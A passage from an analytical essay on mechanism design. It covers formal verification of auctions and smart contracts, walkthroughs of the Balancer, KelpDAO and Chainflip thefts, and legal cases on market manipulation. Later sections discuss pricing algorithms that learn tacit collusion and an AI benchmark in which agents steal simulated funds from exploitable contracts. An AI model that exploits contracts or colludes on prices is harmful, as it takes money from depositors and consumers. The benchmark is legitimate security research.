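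Researchers could test whether keeping loans below the cost of manipulation protects lenders that run on smart contracts. For every large lender, they would calculate in advance the lowest cost of moving each price it uses and the most a thief could borrow as a result, then record losses for a year. If nearly all the losses fell on lenders where a thief could borrow more than the manipulation cost, the rule would be reliable. If many fell on lenders that satisfied the rule, as Kava Lend's BUSD market might have appeared to if researchers had looked only at the token's price, designers would do better to focus on checking quantities and the assets behind each token.

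## Can the software be proved to match the mechanism?

Kava Lend's rule for sharing out interest was reasonable, but its code misbehaved when the net supply was almost zero. Programmers use formal verification to catch such errors before anyone loses money. They write a precise specification of what the program should do and a mathematical model of what its code does. They then prove that the model satisfies the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

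For a second-price auction with bids *b<sub>j</sub>*, the specification might require the winner *w* and the price *p* to satisfy

$$b_w \ge b_j \text{ for every } j, \qquad p = \max_{j \neq w} b_j.$$

Suppose a programmer implements a second-price auction by finding the highest bid and charging the highest bid below it. This works unless the top two bids are equal. If Ada and Ben both bid 100 and a third bidder bids 30, the winner should pay 100, but the program charges 30. If Ben values the item at 80 and expects Ada to bid 100, he can bid 100 too. If the auction breaks ties by lot, he then has an even chance of winning the item for 30. Random tests would seldom produce such a tie, but an attempt to prove the code correct would fail on this case because the code doesn't meet its specification there.

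If the specification had required only that the winner never pay more than its own bid, the faulty program would have satisfied it, and the proof would have been correct.

### Four gaps

Ada's theorem concerns an abstract auction, but she bids in a deployed system, and something can go wrong at each step between the two.

- The specification may leave out something the theorem needs, such as the exact price.
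- The code may not satisfy the specification. Formal verification tackles this gap directly, but only for the model of the code. If the model uses exact fractions and the computer rounds, the proof doesn't cover rounding errors.
- People may be running a different version from the one somebody checked. In June 2026 the exchange Chainflip sent a customer's money to the wrong address because one operator's computer still ran a release older than a fix shipped weeks before, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* on that episode.
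- The deployed code may faithfully obey a thief who holds the right key or has deceived the right operator.

Reviewers can also check the right code without noticing that the product doesn't use it. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard* describes hardware wallets that generated secret keys with a weak software source of randomness for five years. At least 15 reviews confirmed that the code for the proper hardware source was present, but none checked that the key generator called it. Thieves took bitcoin worth about $114 million.

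### Verified auctions and exchanges

In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2013) used Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, to prove that the VCG mechanism for packages of goods is a function, meaning that any valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome. The rule "choose the highest total" does not guarantee this by itself, because allocations can tie. If Cara had valued the two radio licences from the earlier example at 130, as much as Dan and Eve together, two allocations would have had the highest total.

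According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), the project also proved that the auction allocates only the goods on sale and never sets a negative price. It specified the auction twice, once in roughly textbook form and once as a procedure a computer can follow, and proved the two versions equivalent. Isabelle then generated a working program from the procedure.

These results do not include truthfulness, which researchers have machine-checked separately for the one-item auction. After two simplifications, one system verified it for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. Caminati and his colleagues listed faster ways of computing the winners as future work, and expected such tools to have "only a second order effect" on auction design.

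Proofs have a more immediate use at stock exchanges, where regulators already set requirements for the matching software. Many exchanges open the day with a call auction, which collects buy and sell orders and then matches them all at once. The result must be uniform (everyone trades at one price), individually rational (nobody pays more or receives less than their stated limit) and fair (no buyer trades ahead of one who offered more, and no seller ahead of one who asked less).

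Suppose three buyers will pay up to 10, 8 and 5 for one share each, and three sellers will accept no less than 3, 6 and 9. Pairing 10 with 9, 8 with 6 and 5 with 3 produces three trades, but no single price is acceptable to all six traders. At a price of 7, only the buyers at 10 and 8 and the sellers at 3 and 6 trade, and no other single price allows more trades.

*Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (2020) uses the Coq proof assistant to prove that the algorithm that exchanges use to find an opening price always produces the largest number of trades possible at one price. It also proves an upper limit on the number of trades when prices may differ. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) also covers fairness and individual rationality, and generates programs from the proofs in two ordinary programming languages. An exchange could run such a program itself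 or use it to check the output of its existing software. *Double Auctions* (2024) takes the second approach, using real data from an exchange. This approach doesn't require proving anything about the exchange's own code, because the checker examines each day's trades.

None of the three properties makes honest bidding the best strategy. If the exchange sets the price halfway between the last buyer's limit of 8 and the last seller's limit of 6, that buyer can claim a limit of 6.5 and pay 6.25 instead of 7. The proofs show that the software follows the rule, which is what regulators ask for, but not whether the rule rewards honest bidding.

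### Balancer's rounding error

On 3 November 2025, thieves took more than 100 million dollars from Balancer, a DeFi exchange whose code several firms had audited and one had partly verified. The attack hit pools of tokens that trade near a known rate, such as ether and a token that represents deposited ether. These pools use a more complicated equation than the constant-product rule. Depositors hold shares, which are also tokens that people can trade in the pool.

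A contract stores amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, with 10<sup>18</sup> units to one ether. Before applying its equation, Balancer multiplied each amount by the token's exchange rate to convert it to a common measure, and always rounded the result down. In one attack described by Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, the exchange rate was about 1.058 and the attacker withdrew 17 units.

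$$17 \times 1.058 \approx 17.99 \;\longrightarrow\; 17$$

The contract charged the attacker for 17 units when he had taken almost 18. On an ordinary trade, the same error is a fraction of one unit in many quintillions, so the pool loses almost nothing. The attacker therefore first had to make the pool tiny, which he did with the pool's own shares. As a made-up example without fees, suppose the pool holds 1,000 ether and has issued 1,000 shares.

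- Balancer lets a trader make a batch of trades and settle up only at the end. The attacker sells the pool 990 shares he doesn't have and takes 990 ether, which leaves 10 ether behind the other 10 shares.
- With many small trades that exploit the rounding, he removes 9 of those 10 ether without paying for them. Each share is now worth a tenth of an ether.
- He buys the 990 shares he owes for 99 ether and settles his debt.

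He keeps 900 ether, of which 9 came directly from rounding and 891 from buying shares at a tenth of their earlier price. In the real attack, the balances left in the pool were worth far less than a cent, so the rounding trades earned practically nothing. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, count 65 small trades in a single transaction and a total loss of 128.64 million dollars in under 30 minutes. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of over 125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and reports that about 45 million was recovered. Copycats repeated the attack on other blockchains within minutes.

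### What the 2022 proofs covered

The security company Certora examined Balancer's stable pools in 2022 with its own automated prover. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that Certora proved.

- All users' shares together never exceed the total number the pool has issued.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These are solvency properties that rule out shares created from nothing. In the example, the pool has 1,000 shares before and after the theft, and the attacker pays for each share he buys back, but he pays too little. Certora acknowledges that neither property constrained individual trades or the direction of rounding.

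It also names two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that swapping a token for another and back again should never leave a trader with more than he started with. The other is that no operation should lower the value of a share. If *D* is the pool's value and *S* the number of shares, and primes mark their values after the operation, this means

$$\frac{D'}{S'} \ge \frac{D}{S}.$$

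The example violates this property, because the ratio falls from 1 to 0.1. If no single operation can lower the ratio, no sequence of operations can either, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate the batch of 65 trades, just as Grace didn't have to list Hugo's possible actions.

Even a better specification might not have been enough. Certora writes that simplified versions of the pool's mathematical functions made the proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors. A prover using a model without the rounding could have confirmed that share values never fall, even though the real contract let them fall.

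The third version of Balancer, which this attack did not affect, states a rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved the there-and-back property only for a simplified pool, because the full system was too complex for the prover, and added ordinary tests for the rest.

### Was the flaw in the code the auditors reviewed?

After the theft, three firms that sell security reviews published accounts of their earlier work. Each had a reason to show that it hadn't simply overlooked the flaw, but the dates and scopes they give are specific enough for outsiders to check against the published code.

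The faulty rounding was harmless at first. In the earliest pools, the conversion only adjusted for decimal places, and a programmer noted in a comment that it caused no rounding error unless somebody changed the conversion factor. Later pools multiplied that factor by an exchange rate, which made the error exploitable. Brener and his colleagues date the first such change to 16 July 2021 and the one in the pools that were robbed to 20 September. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* covers three of the reviews in the table.

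| Review | What it examined | Was the exploitable combination there? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The first stable and weighted pools | No, only the harmless rounding |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | An early version of the system | No |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the stable pool and its mathematics | In other pools, outside the review |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | A different type, linear pools | Yes, reported with "undetermined severity" |
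| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool later robbed | Yes, but the mathematics library was out of scope |
| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools, with a prover | Yes, missed |

OpenZeppelin's account holds up, although its second review began five weeks after the first dangerous change entered the same project. Trail of Bits saw the problem in 2021 but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. Its explanation for 2022 is less complete, because excluding the mathematics library from the review doesn't by itself show that the faulty line was outside it. BlockSec locates the error in the pool's swap function, which rounds the amount before passing it to the equation.

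Certora began investigating the attack at 10:15 and had found the cause by 12:30. Having the thief's transactions to study helped a great deal, but people who knew there was a flaw could evidently find it.

When a later pool broke the condition in the programmer's comment, no check failed. If the condition had been an explicit assumption in a machine-checked proof, and Balancer had rerun the proof after every change, the check would have failed in 2021. That would have helped only if the developers had refused to release the version that failed.

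### A correct contract and a forged message

KelpDAO, which issues a token called rsETH, lost 292 million dollars on 18 April 2026 although its contract had no flaw. The token also circulates on blockchains other than Ethereum. A contract on Ethereum held rsETH in escrow and released it when it received a message from another blockchain. LayerZero, a messaging service, relies on outside verifiers to confirm that such messages are genuine. KelpDAO's contract required approval from only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

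According to LayerZero's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Blamed for $290m KelpDAO Crypto Heist*, the thieves took over two of the computers from which this verifier read the state of the other blockchain and replaced their software. They flooded the remaining computers with traffic until the verifier switched to the compromised pair and approved a message about a transfer that had not happened. Bitcoinist's *LayerZero Breaks Silence On $290M KelpDAO Crypto Exploit* adds that the compromised computers sent false data only to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring system. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) less precisely describes the verifier as a compromised signer, though by LayerZero's account the thieves never got into the verifier itself.

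A programmer could have proved that the contract released tokens only when the verifier approved, and that proof would still hold. But depositors needed a guarantee that it released tokens only after a real transfer. Proving this requires also assuming that the verifier never approves a false message, because the contract cannot read other blockchains.

LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for relying on a single verifier against its advice. According to CryptoPotato's *After Disputing LayerZero Claims, KelpDAO Prepares Chainlink CCIP Migration* (2026), KelpDAO replied that this setup was common, that LayerZero's own templates led developers to it, and that LayerZero had reviewed and approved KelpDAO's choices. LayerZero has since said it will no longer approve messages for applications with a single verifier.

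A second verifier would help only if it could fail separately from the first. If each has a one in 100 chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If both read from the same computers, that chance stays close to one in 100.

Runtime Verification argues that KelpDAO should have modelled the whole system, naming every party it trusted and working out what would happen if each one failed. The escrow held 1.07 billion dollars, so the consequences listed for the verifier failing would have been alarming. But the company sells this service, and a short checklist would also have flagged a setting of "one verifier". The company's better point is that teams usually buy audits and monitoring separately, without listing what the system depends on, so they can't tell what they have left out.

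### Chainflip's 150 key holders

Chainflip had spread its trust far more widely. Its vaults opened only when at least 100 of 150 validators, the computers that run the network, signed together. Each held one share of the signing key, and the shares changed every three days. Even if a thief had a 50% chance of breaking into each validator, independently of the others, he would collect the 100 shares he needed less than once in 30,000 attempts.

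On 21 November 2026 a thief emptied Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, taking about $12.6 million. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the investigators' findings so far, some of which they have not fully confirmed. The day before, the thief had registered as a validator by putting up the minimum stake. He never joined the group that signs, but registration was enough for other validators to accept connections from his machine. He used a memory-safety flaw in a third-party networking library to run his own code on validators' machines and copy their key shares. The calculation treats validators as independent, but they are not when they all run the same faulty library.

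The first reports, which put the whole attack at under ten minutes, covered only the Ethereum vault. The Bitcoin theft came half an hour earlier, and an automated monitor detected it within eight minutes. Chainflip was still testing that monitor, which had raised false alarms before, so its warning went to an internal channel without alerting anyone on duty. A team member raised the alarm an hour after the first theft.

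### Does verification still remove whole classes of error?

Defenders of verification can fairly reply that it was never meant to protect keys, and that it can eliminate certain errors entirely. These include the tie in Ben's auction and, if the specification mentions overflow or the sign of a fee, the arithmetic error at Cetus and the negative fee at Symbiosis, described earlier. Programmers can also prove that code has no memory-safety flaws, as they have for some of the cryptographic code in web browsers, or write in a language whose compiler prevents most of them. Chainflip's own code might have passed every check, since the flaw was in a library somebody else wrote. The loss is therefore an argument for verifying more software, although no exchange can verify everything it runs on.

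When developers fix one class of error, attackers look for others. Trail of Bits reports that the industry paid little attention to rounding errors in 2021, when thieves had easier targets, and that attacks on rounding became common from 2023. Balancer's attackers searched for the amounts that produced the largest rounding error. Fixing one class of error probably makes theft harder, but we can infer little from it about how much thieves will take by other routes.

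Fuzzing, or automated random testing, can check some of what a proof leaves out because it runs the actual code, including its rounding. Trail of Bits recommends concentrating it on the parts that the formal model simplifies. For Balancer, if somebody had written down the share-value property, a prover could have established it for the simplified equation while a fuzzer searched the real pool for violations at very small balances.

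AI systems could make the proofs much easier to produce. The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a team can use proofs from a system it doesn't trust. It can't rely on such a system for the specification, because no program can confirm that a list of properties includes everything the owners care about.

### What would settle the question

The main uncertainty is whether verifiers would have specified the right property before a theft revealed it. Researchers could test this by collecting contracts as they stood on a past date, including some that were later robbed and similar ones that survived, and removing the names. Teams who didn't know the outcomes would write specifications and attempt proofs on a fixed budget. The researchers would then count how many of the later thefts violated a property the teams had listed, and how many the teams missed because the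 property was absent, the model was too simple or the theft didn't involve the code.

An AI system could do the same work on thousands of contracts, but its training data may include accounts of the famous thefts. A fair test would use contracts robbed after its training ended, or flaws planted by the researchers. If the lists caught most thefts that exploited coding errors, at a cost well below the losses, exchanges would have a strong reason to demand proofs before launch. If the lists missed most of these thefts, money would be better spent on limiting how much can leave a contract in an hour, which would also have slowed the thefts from KelpDAO and Chainflip.

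## Can surveillance and law stop what the rules allow?

A limit on withdrawals caps what a thief can take before anyone notices. The law mostly acts later, by making people expect to lose more than they gain. Let *G* be what a scheme earns, *q* the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, and *P* everything the offender then loses, including any gains paid back. The scheme doesn't pay if

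$$qP > G.$$

Suppose a firm can make 10 million by rigging a tender and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 50 million. If the whole firm is worth only 30 million, no fine can be large enough, and the authorities would have to raise the chance of catching it above one in three. They can also reduce the gain by spotting the scheme early and changing the rule that makes it profitable. Nobody can measure the chance of being caught directly, because it depends on how many schemes remain undiscovered.

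### How monitors look for cheating

Electricity grid operators employ market monitors, who review the bids from power plants, ask companies to explain odd ones, propose rule changes and refer suspected cheating to a regulator. Surveillance teams at stock exchanges look for traders whose trades move a price on which they have a larger bet, as Xenia's did with metal. In public procurement, investigators may have only the bids, so economists have devised statistical tests, called screens, to find suspicious ones.

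One screen measures how widely bids are spread. Four firms competing for a road contract might bid 100, 108, 115 and 127. If they formed a ring, the chosen winner might bid 120 while the others bid 122, 123 and 125 to look like competitors. The standard deviation is about 10 per cent of the average bid in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. Martin Huber and David Imhof (2019), in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, combined several such measures and correctly classified more than 80 per cent of a set of Swiss construction tenders as collusive or competitive.

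That error rate is too high to convict anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the screen is wrong one time in five for rigged and honest tenders alike. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so only about one flagged tender in six is rigged. Investigators can use the flagged tenders to decide where to look for messages and payments. A ring that knows about the test can also spread out its losing bids to try to avoid being flagged.

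*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi, 2022) uses a test that is harder to evade. When every bid for a Japanese public-works contract exceeded a secret ceiling, the government asked the same firms to bid again. If the two lowest first-round bids were almost equal, competing firms should have swapped places about half the time, but the lowest bidder nearly always stayed lowest. The study identified about 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition, and they had won close to a fifth of the projects. To pass this test, a ring would have to let chance decide which member got the contract, and that would upset its division of the work.

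### JPMorgan's power plants

In 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary held the right to sell the output of some old gas-fired plants in California. The grid operator, CAISO, seldom used the plants because running them usually cost more than the market price of electricity.

Grid operators schedule most plants a day ahead. If a scheduled plant earns less at market prices than it bid, the operator pays the difference. For example, a plant that bids $50 per megawatt-hour receives another $20 if the price turns out to be $30. These "make-whole" payments protect plants that bid in good faith. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how JPMorgan collected them through its bids.

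- A plant cannot run steadily below some minimum output. CAISO's rules let owners ask up to twice their estimated costs for that minimum, so JPMorgan asked about $90 per megawatt-hour when market prices averaged $30 to $35.
- For any output above the minimum, it bid −$30, which meant that it offered to pay CAISO to take the electricity. If a plant offered 91 megawatt-hours at $90 and another 120 at −$30, the whole package would average about $22 and look cheap to the software, which would schedule the plant.
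- On the day itself, JPMorgan bid slightly above the current price. The software often responded by cutting the plant back to its minimum, and JPMorgan bought back the rest of what it had sold.
- Running at the minimum set one factor in the payment formula to zero. CAISO then paid the full $90 as a make-whole payment, on top of the market revenue for the same electricity.

On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. The make-whole payment was $159,987, which turned a loss into a profit of $125,382. The following month, staff sent executives a spreadsheet that projected profits of $1.5 to $2.0 billion by 2018 if the method worked for all the plants.

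CAISO's monitors noticed, and CAISO got the formula changed in March 2011. JPMorgan moved on to other methods. In one, it bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and $999 for the hours just after midnight the next day. The software planned one day at a time and respected limits on how fast a plant can reduce output, so it had to buy electricity at $999 while the plant wound down. The market price at that hour was about $12. FERC counts twelve strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which began after its enforcement staff had started investigating. The operators responded with four emergency rule changes, each effective from the day they asked for it.

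### A ban on purposes instead of actions

Most of these bids broke no specific rule. (An exception was a Michigan plant for which JPMorgan raised the stated minimum running time from 4 hours to 20. A human operator intervened before it could collect about $2.5 million for burning $123,000 of gas.)

FERC relied instead on its general ban on manipulation, which covers any conduct that works as a fraud on the market, if the trader intends it. Its staff concluded that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software and that JPMorgan made them to collect payments meant for something else. The same −$30 bid would have been legal from an owner who wanted the plant to run. FERC had explained in 2006 that it did not list the forbidden acts because "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

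In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, of which $285 million was a penalty and $125 million was alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts about its bids but neither admitted nor denied manipulation, so no court tested FERC's theory. If the $125 million was the whole gain, a penalty of this size would deter a firm only if it expected to be caught more than 125/410, or about 30 per cent, of the time. In another settlement on FERC's list of penalties, the power company AES repaid $2.97 million and paid a penalty of $3.03 million. By the same calculation, that would deter a firm only if it expected to be caught more than 49 per cent of the time. The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* reports that JPMorgan said the settlement would not materially affect its earnings, and that a consumer advocate called it "a very small fine".

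The early repair probably protected customers more than the fine did, since the first method had been expected to earn over a billion dollars and lasted six months. FERC also let CAISO recalculate what it had paid under the faulty formula since April 2009, a remedy that doesn't require proving what a seller intended. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), the recalculation was expected to recover $52 million from sellers, including JPMorgan.

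### Jane Street and the innocent explanation

Intent is harder to prove when honest traders would make similar trades. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares on days when options on the index expired. SEBI said the firm bought shares and futures to hold the index up while it built much larger option positions that would gain when the index fell. SEBI temporarily barred the firm from trading and ordered it to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about 570 million dollars), the amount it had allegedly gained unlawfully.

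The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports SEBI's figures for all of Jane Street's Indian trading from January 2023 to March 2025. The firm made 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures. Those totals would fit a trader who, like Xenia, accepts a loss in one market to gain more in another. They would also fit index arbitrage, in which a trader buys the cheaper of two closely related assets and sells the more expensive one, so that one side often loses while the other gains. Jane Street says it was doing index arbitrage, and that some bank shares moved against its positions.

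The firm also says that the rules were unclear. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, the firm claims that two reviews in late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, found no proof of manipulation. In February 2025, the exchange warned the firm about large positions. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reports that the firm stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what "large" meant and resumed when nobody told it. SEBI replies that the firm has never clearly explained its trades.

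SEBI lifted the ban in July 2025 after Jane Street paid the deposit. The firm appealed to a tribunal to get more of SEBI's documents, and the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. SEBI had not finished its investigation by then.

### Mango Markets: can anyone lie to a program?

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a smart-contract exchange that lent against the value of its users' positions. He opened two accounts there and used one to bet that the price of MNGO, the platform's token, would rise and the other to bet that it would fall. The bets cancelled out, so a change in price alone would earn him nothing. But he could borrow against whichever bet was winning and abandon the other.

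He bought MNGO on three other exchanges, which pushed the price up, and borrowed against the first account. Then he sold, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second. Mondaq's *Reversals Of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties In Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* reports that four days later he described the trades on Twitter as "legal open market actions".

A New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, the offence of obtaining money by lying over electronic communications. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for different reasons.

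The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Mango Markets had no terms of service, pressing its "borrow" button carried no promise to repay, and the platform itself had valued the collateral. On the other two charges, the judge accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the price but vacated the convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the crimes took place in New York. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) concludes that a platform's code may excuse what a trader does on the platform, but not what he does to prices on other exchanges.

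Prosecutors could have retried him on the two vacated charges, and they also appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their December 2025 brief, in which they point out that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also argue that Mango's program was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of late November 2026.

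### Two brothers and a fine of one ether

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots that make sandwich trades. The brothers ran a validator, which gets occasional turns to add a block to Ethereum. Validators that buy ready-made blocks from specialists must sign a commitment before an intermediary called a relay reveals the contents. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explain how the brothers got around this.

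- Shortly before their turn, they placed eight bait orders in the public queue, and the bots arranged trades on both sides of them.
- They signed the commitment with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
- The network rejected the invalid block. The brothers then signed one of their own, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with large sales of the tokens that the bots had just bought.

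Ethereum fined their validator about one ether, less than 2,000 dollars at the time, for signing two blocks. Detection was almost certain, but the gain was more than 10,000 times the fine.

Their trial for wire fraud and money laundering ended in November 2025 with a hung jury. One juror said that finding the right legal standard "was a struggle for us". On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal after a hung jury, because reversing it would mean a second trial. They could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had already convicted him.

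Clarke found no material false statement. The bait orders contained no promise to the bots, and the zeros could not have misled the relay because it never checked them. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) adds that prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally be a commitment to publish one or pay a penalty. On that reading, the penalty is a price, like the deposits that let winning bidders walk away, and a designer who sets it below the possible gain lets validators pay it and still profit from cheating.

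FERC had treated bids that misled software as deception, but the two judges looked for a false statement and found none. The law explains some of the difference, since FERC has a broad rule against manipulation and settled its case, while prosecutors must prove the crime of wire fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The written rules also mattered. Clarke contrasted the case with spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel. Regulated markets forbid spoofing, so an order there implies that the trader is willing to trade, whereas Ethereum had no terms of use. Platforms with an identifiable operator could therefore help prosecutors by writing down what users may not do. Clarke did not call the brothers' conduct moral, or rule out that it broke a law they were not charged under, as Protos' *Code is Law* notes.

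### Agreement, intent and an owner who can pay

Software makes each part of these cases harder to prove. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, but pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an American appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. Each hotel had chosen the software separately and could ignore its recommendations.

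Recent rules concentrate on software that several competitors share. To settle a federal case, RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, agreed in November 2025 to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to coerce others into adopting its prices. None of these measures clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to avoid price wars by tracking each other's public prices.

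Intent is hard to prove for a related reason. FERC's staff could point to the profit spreadsheet, a slide presentation about capturing make-whole payments, and phone calls in which JPMorgan's traders explained their bids to monitors without mentioning those payments. The traders had found their methods by trying bids and reading CAISO's daily reports on what it paid. A learning algorithm could do the same and leave no spreadsheet or slides. Some language models write out their plans, as the GPT-4 pricing agents did, but a model may not write down everything that influences its choice. Regulators could instead penalise trades for their effect, but they would then also punish firms that were only hedging.

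A penalty also needs somebody to pay it. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars people who develop or use an AI system from using the defense that it caused the harm autonomously. In 2025, SEBI decided that orders from retail investors' trading algorithms must carry an identifier, and it made brokers responsible for them. Both measures help when courts or regulators can reach an owner. An agent that trades from an anonymous blockchain account can lose only its deposit, so to deter cheating, the deposit must exceed the possible gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught.

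### Who guards the guardians?

A firm facing a fine of 50 million would pay almost that much for an official to lose the file. If the official also has a one-in-five chance of being caught, he must stand to lose more than 250 million for honesty to pay, and his own supervisor more than 1.25 billion. After *n* levels of supervision the required penalty is

$$\frac{G}{q^{\,n}}.$$

No official has 250 million to lose. Raising fines to make up for poor detection therefore makes bribery more tempting.

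Hurwicz takes up this problem in the lecture that defines the larger game, starting from the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. He offers several ways to stop the regress. Some people's ethics rule out corruption, and he calls those who also have the power to restrain others "intervenors." Voters can remove officials who tolerate bribery. Ambitious officials may gain more from exposing corruption than from sharing in it, as in his example of a sting operation that advanced the careers of those who ran it. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last. He assumes that the watching works, but the circle would protect nobody if all the guards took bribes.

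Several of these checks operated in the cases above. A week after the JPMorgan settlement, Senators Markey and Warren asked FERC to be more open about how it had reached the terms (*Letter to FERC from Senators Markey and Warren*, 2013). A tribunal is hearing Jane Street's complaint that SEBI changed its standards after the fact. In New York, judges overruled a jury and the prosecutors. Courts can be slow, though, and Tom Hayes waited ten years for Britain's Supreme Court to quash his LIBOR conviction.

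An enforcer can break the rules without being punished if enough voters and colleagues approve, since they decide which violations matter. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) describes how Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ended a minority's obstruction in 1890 by counting silent members as present, which the rules did not allow. The majority backed him, and a few weeks later the House changed its rules to permit it.

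### What would settle the question

The most useful number we lack is the chance of being caught. A grid operator or an exchange could measure it by hiring testers to make manipulative bids at random times without telling the monitors. An independent body would stand ready to reverse every payment. The share of attempts caught and the time taken to catch them would show how large fines need to be. Some testers should be AI agents told only to earn as much as the rules permit. If monitors caught people's schemes much more often than the agents' schemes, penalties based on past cases would be too low. The monitors should also review ordinary trading without knowing which bids were planted, so that the test measures false accusations.

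If the appeals court reinstates Eisenberg's conviction because pressing "borrow" implied a promise, prosecutors will be able to treat more kinds of transactions with software as fraud. If it upholds the acquittal, legislators who want to punish such trades will probably need a rule like FERC's for smart contracts and a regulator to apply it.

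## Does a far more capable adversary change the problem?

Even a bidder who could predict every rival's bid perfectly could do no better than bid truthfully in a second-price auction. The theorem therefore holds however capable the adversary is, but it covers only the choice of a bid. People disagree about how much a far more capable adversary could gain in other ways.

On one view, a far more capable adversary makes the problem different in kind. Nobody has a complete list of what participants can do in a deployed system, and designers tend to learn about moves such as coded bids or the use of bankruptcy court only after somebody has tried them. Human attackers run out of time and ideas, but a more capable adversary would keep finding new moves however many the designer had blocked.

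The other view is that a far more capable adversary changes the problem only in degree. Proofs and ordinary precautions stop the cheap attacks, so the remaining ones cost more, and an attack is still worthwhile only if it earns more than it costs. Defenders can also run the same AI on their own systems to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

These views imply different answers to a question about searching. Suppose a defender searches a system for 1,000 hours and fixes every flaw it finds. If the system had 12 flaws and 1,000 hours were enough to find them all, an attacker who searches for a million hours finds nothing. But suppose every tenfold increase in searching uncovers three more flaws, without end. A defender who searches for *D* hours then leaves an attacker who searches for *A* hours

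$$3\log_{10}\frac{A}{D}$$

flaws to find, or nine in this case. The defender never finishes the job and is safe only while it searches as hard as the attacker.

Smart contracts provide the best measurements so far, because researchers can copy a real contract, let an AI agent attack the copy and calculate how much money it would have stolen.

### What AI agents can steal in simulation

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a private copy of the blockchain, the contract's source code, a million units of the network's currency and one hour. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts.

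The models might have read about the older thefts in training, but thieves robbed 34 of the contracts after the models' training data ended. The agents successfully attacked 19 of these, for simulated takings of up to 4.6 million dollars. Claude Opus 4.5 alone robbed 13 of the 20 newest. Over the preceding year, the simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months, but two contracts account for 92 per cent of the 4.6 million, so that rate mostly reflects how well each model did on those two. Every contract in the set had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, and the set leaves out stolen keys and deceived staff, which cause much of the real loss.

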